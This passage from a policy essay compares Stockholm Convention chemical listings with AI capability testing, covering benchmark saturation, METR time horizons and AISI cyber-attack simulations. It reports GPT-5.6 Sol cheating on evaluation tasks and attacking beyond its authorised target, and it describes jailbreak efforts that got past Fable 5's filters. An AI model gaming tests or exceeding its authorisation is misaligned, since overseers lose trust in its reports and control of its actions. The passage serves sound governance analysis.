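A specific exemption lets countries keep using a listed chemical for a particular purpose for a limited time. The committee had recommended several for chlorpyrifos, including for control of locusts, cattle ticks, insects that attack the wood in building foundations, and certain pests of rice, citrus, peanuts and sugarcane. The conference added more, such as control of leaf-cutting ants, which is on the final list published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment but was not on the committee's. Governments also brought new information about uses of medium-chain paraffins, including in defence.

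According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the uses that the conference added for the three chemicals were ones the committee either hadn't known about or had examined and found not to need an exemption. The committee had some warning in September 2024, when its member from Cameroon asked for an exemption for cotton and its member from Sierra Leone asked for one for maize. A working group had concluded that affordable alternatives existed for both, but the two members pointed out that governments could raise the matter again at the conference.

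IPEN complained that governments had added many exemptions "just in case", without review or justification, and that this damaged the convention's credibility. A South African observer said the conference appeared to have undone the committee's work, and wanted governments to show that they had assessed several alternatives before asking for an exemption.

Dawson had earlier noted that parties were entitled to ask for further exemptions, though he also recalled that the committee had had limited time to examine every use. Lamin Jaiteh, the Gambian member, said the conference had political considerations that a scientific committee did not. Cameroon's member welcomed the conference's flexibility and thought the committee had overlooked good evidence. An American observer argued that the convention did not require parties to justify their need for an exemption, and that the long-term aim of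 ending production mattered more than minimising small uses.

The complaint is strongest for uses that nobody had examined at all. But some of the missing information may have been unobtainable during the review. Manufacturers of cars or aircraft often don't know which chemicals their suppliers' components contain, and many suppliers disclose this only when the law requires it. Xiao observed that data on medium-chain paraffins had been hard to collect before the listing. Several members suggested approaching industry at the screening or risk-profile stage, which would give companies longer to investigate without lengthening the review.

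### A perfect record, with qualifications

Despite these delays, the conference has never permanently rejected a chemical that the committee recommended. By September 2024 it had listed all 22, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and it listed the next three in 2025.

This is good evidence that a slow review can produce recommendations that governments accept. It is weaker evidence that they accept strict controls, because they can agree to a listing but add exemptions or soften the definition. For example, several committee members recalled that the 3 percent concentration threshold in the medium-chain paraffin entry was meant to make ratification easier.

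The record also leaves out proposals that are still in committee, as short-chain paraffins were for ten years. If the conference almost always follows the committee's recommendations, a government that opposes a listing has good reason to contest the evidence before the committee decides. This tactic would work better against a listing in an AI annex, because each year of delay would also make the test results less relevant.

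## How quickly AI test results go out of date

Even a chemical that passes every stage of the Stockholm process on time takes four or five years to go from screening to legal force. AI tests can go out of date much sooner. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, enlarged its best-known set of tasks because the leading models were becoming too capable for it to measure well. By May METR was warning that the enlarged set could not reliably measure the strongest models.

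That is only one set of tasks, and it mostly covers general software skills. Results are more mixed in a wider survey of benchmarks.

### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They drew candidates from AI developers' reports and heavily cited papers, kept those with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, and added a few others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.

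For each benchmark they compared the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce. Call the two scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the number of questions n. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the square root of n as the test's effective size, n_eff.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical chance variation: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff].
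3. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the saturation index, e^(−R²).

The index runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 when the top scores are too close together to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 86 percent. The effective size is 20, the standard error is about 0.103, and R is about 0.39. The index is then about 0.86, which counts as high.

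The square root in the first step has a large effect on the index. Akhtar and colleagues use it because some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise look almost free of noise. But if all 400 questions counted in the example, the index would drop from 0.86 to about 0.05, which counts as low. When the researchers made this change across the whole sample, the benchmarks' ranking changed little, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many benchmarks are saturated.

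With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This combined share was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5 percent among those more than 60 months old.

This evidence for rapid decay is weaker than it may appear. The trend with age was not statistically significant, although age was one of the more consistent predictors in a model that included many factors. The study also measured each benchmark only once, so it cannot show how long any of them took to saturate. If developers tend to abandon saturated benchmarks and stop updating their leaderboards, the old ones that remain in the sample would make benchmarks look more durable than they are.

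The index may also overstate saturation in some cases. It measures how closely the top scores are bunched and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored around 30 percent could therefore produce a high index, even though a better model could still score much higher. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

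The figure for young benchmarks probably matters more for a treaty. Over two-fifths of them had already lost much of their ability to distinguish between the best models. If a committee chose a new benchmark when it screened a proposal, there would be a serious risk of that benchmark being saturated by the end of a two-year review.

How a treaty body could design a test that lasts is less clear. Private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. A treaty body would probably want to keep questions about weapons secret anyway. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though this partly results from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has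 a smaller standard error.

Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than others of similar age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, which remained unsaturated despite long exposure. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, has been less durable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9 percent on it.

### The life of METR's task suite

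METR's tests show what saturation looks like from month to month. They measure a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they take a person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled professionals on most of them and estimates how long the rest would take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not necessarily mean that it works for two hours.

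METR has the model attempt each task several times and then fits a curve to the results. The chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete half of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a few long tasks, and one or two lucky successes can change it a lot.

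METR enlarged its task suite in January to try to fix this. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. The change helped at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model on this measure, the top of the error range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

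METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The speed of progress surprised people who follow these tests closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from 14 January, when the best horizon was about five hours. Cotra had expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra had joined METR and thought the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

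A METR note from March shows how much that figure depended on choices in the analysis. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. Correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of its success on a few research tasks. Anthropic, its developer, said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

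On 8 May METR added an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and posted its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. METR detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model under the same test set-up, so the result depended on how the testers scored it. R&D World reports the three answers:

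| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If a treaty had listed systems with a time horizon above 40 hours, regulators could not have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol was covered, even using a test conducted that month.

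In September METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and tested it on five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. An expert may learn a good deal from five well-chosen tasks, but the results leave more to judgement than those from a suite of 228, and governments could dispute that judgement.

METR published a larger update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new results for public models and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did much worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them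 to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of their designs useful.

METR was able to extend the test suite, but this took most of a year. During that time the models kept changing, and METR's best public measurements of the strongest ones ranged from very uncertain to unusable.

### The cost of harder tests

Longer tasks are expensive because people have to complete them to establish how long they take. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated that getting two human completions for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Designing the tasks would cost extra, and models might saturate them before the tasks were finished.

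The same researcher predicted that if AI progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading systems. This is one person's forecast about results that set an upper limit on what a model can do. Results showing that a model can do something may hold for longer, since new models seldom lose an ability that older ones had.

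Signs of the problem were already visible in early 2026. According to the researcher, Opus 4.6 scored too well for the tests Anthropic had been using to rule out a higher level of danger. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague. They may well have been right, but a rival government would have little reason to accept a developer's staff survey as evidence.

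Trials with human participants can also become less reliable over time. METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI made software developers faster, in which the developers did some of their work without it. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain work because they expected AI to speed it up. The *Progress Report* concludes that the method had become unreliable and that the true speed-up was probably larger than the data suggested. Trials of help with biological weapons use novices and set tasks, so they may avoid this problem. But it could become hard to find a comparison group willing to work without AI, or used to doing so.

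### Coding and hacking benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of whether models can fix real software problems, had lost its value. The reasons had little to do with models' ability. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's findings, many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

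Bad checks make a model look weaker and prior exposure makes it look stronger, so a treaty body could not correct for these faults by raising or lowering a threshold. It would have to inspect the tasks one by one, and it might not realize this until years after it had adopted the test.

Cybersecurity is closer to what a treaty would list. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. No later model can score higher, so if an annex used ExploitBench to sort systems into levels of danger, every future system at least as capable as Astra would be placed in the same level.

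OpenAI's announcement also contains a worrying result that soon went out of date. The company tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures behaviour rather than ability, and developers can train a model to behave differently. If a committee had proposed a listing in the summer because of the 48 percent figure, opponents could have objected by the autumn that a newer model never did this.

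On some tests, AI models still have plenty of room to improve. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Tests like this may stay useful longer than exam-style benchmarks, but people have to judge the answers, which makes the tests slower to run and easier for a government to dispute.

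### How often new models appear

Even a perfect test result applies only to the model tested. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol ready for outside testing in June 2026, launched GPT-6 Astra in September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a company would release nine or ten major models during the two years that the Stockholm committee needs for an uncontested review.

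Testers also struggle to keep up. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its capacity is limited. After the update of 8 May, its results page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A treaty body with more money could test more models, but it would also need access to them, and developers eventually withdraw old models. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer public. If a committee were asked to repeat a disputed test three years later, the model might no longer be available.

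Not every new release is a large improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes releases easier to compare. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and listed Astra's earlier record as 169. The best score therefore rose five points in roughly two months, whereas it had previously been rising by about 14 points a year.

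Astra's score had meanwhile risen from 166 to 169, presumably because Epoch had more results. The revision was larger than Astra's original lead over Fable 5.1. A combined index may stay useful longer than any one benchmark, but a treaty that set a threshold on it would have to specify which edition counts.

### Growth while a committee deliberates

METR's trend gives a rough estimate of how much models might improve between a test and a decision. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of T months.

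METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months, based on models from 2019 to 2025. More recent models have improved faster, with doubling times on METR's enlarged suite of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the recent figure at about 3.5 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months for the November update, citing press coverage of it. Four months is therefore a slightly cautious figure for the current pace, and seven months is a reasonable guess for a slower one.

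| Delay | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 20 months | 7 times | 32 times |
| 40 months | 52 times | 1,024 times |

The three chemicals listed under the Stockholm Convention in 2025 took about forty months to get from screening to a decision. The six months' notice that governments must get before the conference votes is only part of that time.

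The bottom row is an illustration, not a forecast. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth of 1,024 times would extend that to about twenty years of work. Nobody has evidence that the trend will hold for that long, and small changes in the doubling time, d, greatly change the result. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to seven halfway through a 40-month delay, growth would be about 230 times instead of 1,024.

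The forum post predicts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed partly to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they cannot do indefinitely. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons of individual models were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's choice of tasks also matters, since its own revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

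The meaning of a doubling is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. They hardly get harder between about two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in those years probably reflects the scale more than improvement in the models.

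Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more basic objection, that tidy test tasks exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

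If real-world ability grows more slowly than test scores, evidence about real-world ability should last longer, which would favour a treaty that relies on realistic trials. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence for that conclusion. Neither measure tracks danger directly, since a model whose time horizon doubles does not become twice as useful to someone building a weapon.

The formula is more dependable over short periods, and it can also give a rough estimate of how long a test will stay useful. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the best model had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. The suite proved reliable up to about 16 hours, three times as long. At one doubling every four months, models would need about six months to reach that limit, but METR posted its warning after a little more than three.

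Doubling the length of the longest tasks extends the life of a suite by only one doubling time. At the current pace, the million dollars of human testing in the METR researcher's example might therefore pay for about four more months. A suite built in advance to outlast a 40-month review at that pace would need tasks that take a person about twenty years, and testers would have no practical way to time anyone doing them.

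## Which findings stay valid while a committee deliberates

A finding can remain valid after the test that produced it is outdated. Testers may be unable to build a task suite that stays difficult for forty months, but if a model broke into a simulated company network in April 2026, that will still be true in 2030. Other findings from the same month were out of date by that summer.

A dioxin stays the same chemical through a four-year review, but "the most capable AI system" will refer to a different system by the end, so a claim about it can become false even if it was correct when made.

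### Three kinds of claim

How long a finding lasts depends largely on the kind of claim it makes.

| Claim | What can overturn it | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
| "This model did X" | A fault in the original test | Listing the ability |
| "No model can do X" | A new model, a new version of an old one, or better elicitation | Not listing the ability, for a short time |
| "This model adds so much risk" | Changes in defences, safeguards or available alternatives | An exemption, if someone keeps rechecking it |

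Claude Mythos Preview's record includes examples of all three. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to partners such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could secure their own software. It did not plan to release the model generally.

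On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. It gave the approved organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

### What Mythos Preview did

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

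AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. This narrow conclusion is hard to overturn, and later tests strengthened it. The finding could support listing the ability to attack weakly defended networks, but not an entry covering all cyberattacks.

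The evidence on exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw, also held. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used nearly saturated benchmarks.

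It is less clear that Mythos was better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) calls the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models "just not true".

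Epoch AI takes a position between the two. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

A trial that gave old and new models the same budget would help settle the matter. A committee that waited a few months would also have had better evidence on this point. By convention, researchers wait about 90 days before disclosing a new flaw, to give users time to update their software, and Anthropic was still withholding most of the details in May.

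A model's success on a test can mislead a committee if the test questions were in its training data, because the score may reflect memory rather than ability. The Frontier Model Forum includes checks for this among its conditions for a fair comparison. A long review gives other researchers more time to discover the problem.

A result can also outlast access to the model. In June, for example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, following a US government order. A listing would be easier to defend if a second tester had already reproduced the result, or if an independent institute kept a copy of the model.

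Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers had fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic described it, so attacks using it no longer worked on updated machines. A committee could still cite the discovery as evidence of what the model can do, but not as evidence that OpenBSD users remained at risk.

### What it failed to do

In the April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack, on a network that includes industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. No other model had completed the simulation either.

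In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. According to Epoch AI, partners had been using this newer version since 7 April. The negative finding was therefore already wrong about the model in use when AISI published it.

Even without a delay, a committee could make the same mistake by assuming that two versions with the same name have the same abilities.

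Failures also depend on the testing budget. For one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within this limit, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. That is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a committee could not treat the results as the most a model can do.

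A failure is even weaker evidence that a model can't do a task when the model had only a few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. Even a model with a 26 percent success rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

Sometimes a test's rules make a success count as a failure. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, a model must crash a program by using a particular flaw. Epoch AI notes that the instructions don't make this requirement very clear, and that leading models crash the programs more than 95 percent of the time if any flaw counts. Some of the recorded failures may therefore come from models that crashed the program using a different flaw.

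A finding that no model has a certain ability could justify leaving that ability off the list only while testers keep checking, so the decision would need an expiry date. A finding about one weak model should last longer, because new releases don't affect it, and might support exempting that model. The exemption would still be risky if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone could then train the model further, which the original testers had not tried.

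### How much risk it added

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company counts a model's help to attackers only if they could not get it from other sources. Its assessment of the same model can therefore change as other sources change.

Safeguards changed fastest. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public. The release came less than three months after the company restricted the first model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

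The danger remained, because Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 instead had filters that detected requests about hacking and several other subjects and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to remove the safeguards completely, and found none. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic itself had judged that safeguards were inadequate in May and adequate in June, and it had a commercial interest in the second conclusion. A treaty body would want independent tests of the safeguards before relying on either judgement.

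Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get past the filters and have Fable 5 identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, so the method gave attackers little new. It still trained another filter, which blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. An assessment of Fable 5's safeguards from 9 June would therefore have been out of date by the end of the month.

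The ability to finish the simulated attack, which only Mythos Preview had shown in April, was also no longer rare by July. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights within days. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Four models already on public release had also completed the simulation. Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the most capable American models, reaching step 17 on average while they reached step 28.5.

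This creates a problem for any listing that depends on added risk. As more models gain an ability, each one adds less risk relative to the others, even if the total risk is growing. In late July, an opponent of listing could have argued that controls on Mythos Preview would achieve little because attackers had other options. A supporter could have cited the same options as evidence that the ability was spreading and that states needed to list it.

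Defences matter too, but they improved more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most of the usual 90-day period remained, but acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Users are protected only once they install a fix, so the risk from a known flaw falls gradually and at different speeds in different places.

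For these reasons, it would make more sense to list an ability because a model has demonstrated it, and to use estimates of added risk when granting exemptions. Those exemptions might resemble Anthropic's two forms of access. One would let approved defenders use a dangerous model if ordinary models could not do the job as well. The other would let the public use it with safeguards, as long as independent testers kept trying to break them.

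### Reasoning from one model to the next

By the time a committee meets, developers will often have replaced the models that its evidence covers. The committee will then have to decide how far results for the old models apply to the new ones.

Chemists do something similar with read-across, which fills gaps in the data on one chemical with data on a closely related one. The Stockholm committee's 2025 dispute over brominated dioxins was partly about this method. Scientists know far more about chlorinated dioxins, which have been on the convention's list since 2001.

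The drafters explained their reasoning in a *2nd draft revised risk profile* (UK government, 2026). The brominated chemicals have the same basic structure as their chlorinated relatives, with bromine atoms in place of some or all of the chlorine. Both groups break down slowly and bind to the same receptor in living cells, which leads to similar toxic effects. Guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, permits read-across when chemicals with similar structures have similar properties or properties that follow a regular pattern. Using computer models and data on the chlorinated chemicals, the drafters estimated that most brominated variants have half-lives above the convention's limits of two months in water and six months in soil.

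According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Xiao, the Chinese member, objected that read-across could introduce uncertainty. Raj, the Indian member, noted the lack of experiments and of studies of exposed people, and a Russian observer rejected models as a substitute for experiments. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia supported the method because the dangers of chlorinated dioxins were well known. An Austrian observer found it acceptable because both groups act on the same receptor.

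The objections were stronger for some variants than for others. The revised profile counts 4,810 possible variants, and its drafters selected 19 of the purely brominated ones, along with some mixed ones, for closer study. As an American observer had suggested, their conclusion covers only variants with four or more bromine or chlorine atoms, for which the evidence of persistence is best. The February 2026 text still had brackets around its references to long-range transport and human health, the two points on which members had not agreed.

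AI researchers already reason in a similar way. Epoch AI drew most of its evidence from Mythos Preview but expected its conclusions to apply to Mythos 5 as well. This was a modest extrapolation, since Anthropic had made both models two months apart and its own tests showed a small improvement.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. A chemist can describe how two molecules differ and often explain why the difference matters, but nobody can yet tell from the structure of two large AI models how well each will hack. Similar scores on old tests are a much less reliable guide to what a new model can do than a shared receptor is to what a new drug will do.

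AI models also tend to gain abilities and seldom lose them, so a model's successor can probably do the tasks it could, but is not likely to fail at all the same ones. By contrast, either chlorinated or brominated dioxins could turn out to be the more toxic group.

Safeguards are another difference between AI models and chemicals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but one blocks hacking requests that the other will answer. Two samples of the same molecule would not differ like this. Test results for the safeguards therefore cannot carry over from one to the other, though results for the underlying ability can.

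Developers use a riskier form of this reasoning to clear new models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer may treat a new model as acceptably safe because it scores consistently lower than an older model that was judged safe enough to release. If the older model later turns out to be more dangerous than thought, every clearance that relied on it loses its justification.

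A treaty could therefore presume that a successor has its predecessor's dangerous abilities, and let the developer present evidence that it doesn't. States should not presume that a successor also has its predecessor's limits. Xiao's argument that the burden of proof lies with those who want a listing would presumably come up again. It would be easier to answer if a convincing test had already shown the predecessor's dangerous abilities, because the committee would be extending that finding to the successor rather than guessing at a new danger.

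### Listing a class

States could avoid repeating this argument for every new model by listing a class of models. The Stockholm Convention lists PFOA, a fluorinated chemical, together with its salts and related compounds, so a new compound that fits the definition is covered without another vote. This would be a large advantage for AI, since companies release several models a year and could otherwise escape a listing by changing a name or version number.

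The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the class. The Stockholm committee maintains indicative lists of chemicals that fall under some of its class entries. Dawson, its chair in 2025, explained that the legal duty comes from the definition in the annex and that the lists only help parties apply it. Xiao replied that the lists' legal status was unclear. He also pointed out that the lists for PFOA and a related group partly overlapped, which could confuse governments and lead them to break the rules accidentally.

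Companies also had trouble. An aerospace industry group identified 82 registered substances connected with the listing of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, and found that some longer-chain products might also contain these paraffins. A plastics industry group wanted standard laboratory methods for the fluorinated chemicals. Buser, the Swiss member, thought these would be hard to provide and suggested collecting existing research instead.

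An AI class would be harder to define. Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" for a tier of its own models that ranks above its Opus models. A regulator could not tell from the label which of another company's models belong in the class, and Anthropic could rename its tiers at any time.

States could instead define the class by what a model can do, such as completing an attack on a small, weakly defended network without human help. They would still have to decide how often a model must succeed. In AISI's tests of "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview three times each, and the newer version of Mythos Preview six times. All four belong to the class if one success is enough, but a threshold of half the attempts would leave only the newer Mythos Preview, although AISI had considered three successes strong enough evidence to warn the public.

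A larger budget could move a model into the class overnight, so the definition would have to set a success rate and a minimum testing effort as well as describe the ability. A technical body could then keep an indicative list of the models it has found to qualify. To avoid the confusion that Xiao described, the treaty would have to state whether the list has legal force and whether a model missing from it might still be covered.

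### What an evaluation record must state

All these judgements depend on knowing exactly what testers did. If a committee is to use a result years later, the record should state at least the following:

- The exact version of the model. AISI's two results for "Cooling Tower" would look contradictory if it had not mentioned that they came from different versions.
- The elicitation, including prompts, any extra training and the effort setting. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its official account of their test results, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test from "max" to "high".
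- The tools and test conditions. In AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview had network access and explicit instructions to attack, and faced no active defenders.
- The budget, meaning the tokens or computing time per attempt, the number of attempts, and the scoring rule. Some of the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined allow a single attempt, while others count a success if any of eight or 16 attempts works.
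- The safeguards. For their July comparison, CAISI and AISI switched off those of the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have them switched on.
- The dates of the test, its publication and any later corrections.

Testers should also keep detailed results, because later researchers may need figures that nobody thought important at the time. Epoch AI could not include the newer Mythos Preview's success on "Cooling Tower" in its index because AISI had published the number of completed attempts but not the average number of steps.

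Corrections should be visible too. A day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6 and noted the change at the front. A committee working from the first version could see from the later one what had changed.

Some records are too dangerous to publish, such as descriptions of flaws that nobody has repaired. For many of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text describing the flaw. Once the company releases that text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A treaty body could do the same for its own records, but a matching hash doesn't show that the contents are correct. Schneier complained that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its results, and governments could make the same complaint about a sealed record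 unless experts they trusted could read it.

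## Whether computing power and other yardsticks last longer than test results

A record of the computing used to train a model can be far shorter than a record of the model's test results. The amount of computing doesn't depend on prompts, tools or the number of attempts, and it doesn't change when newer models appear. Partly for this reason, most draft AI treaties rely on a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model.

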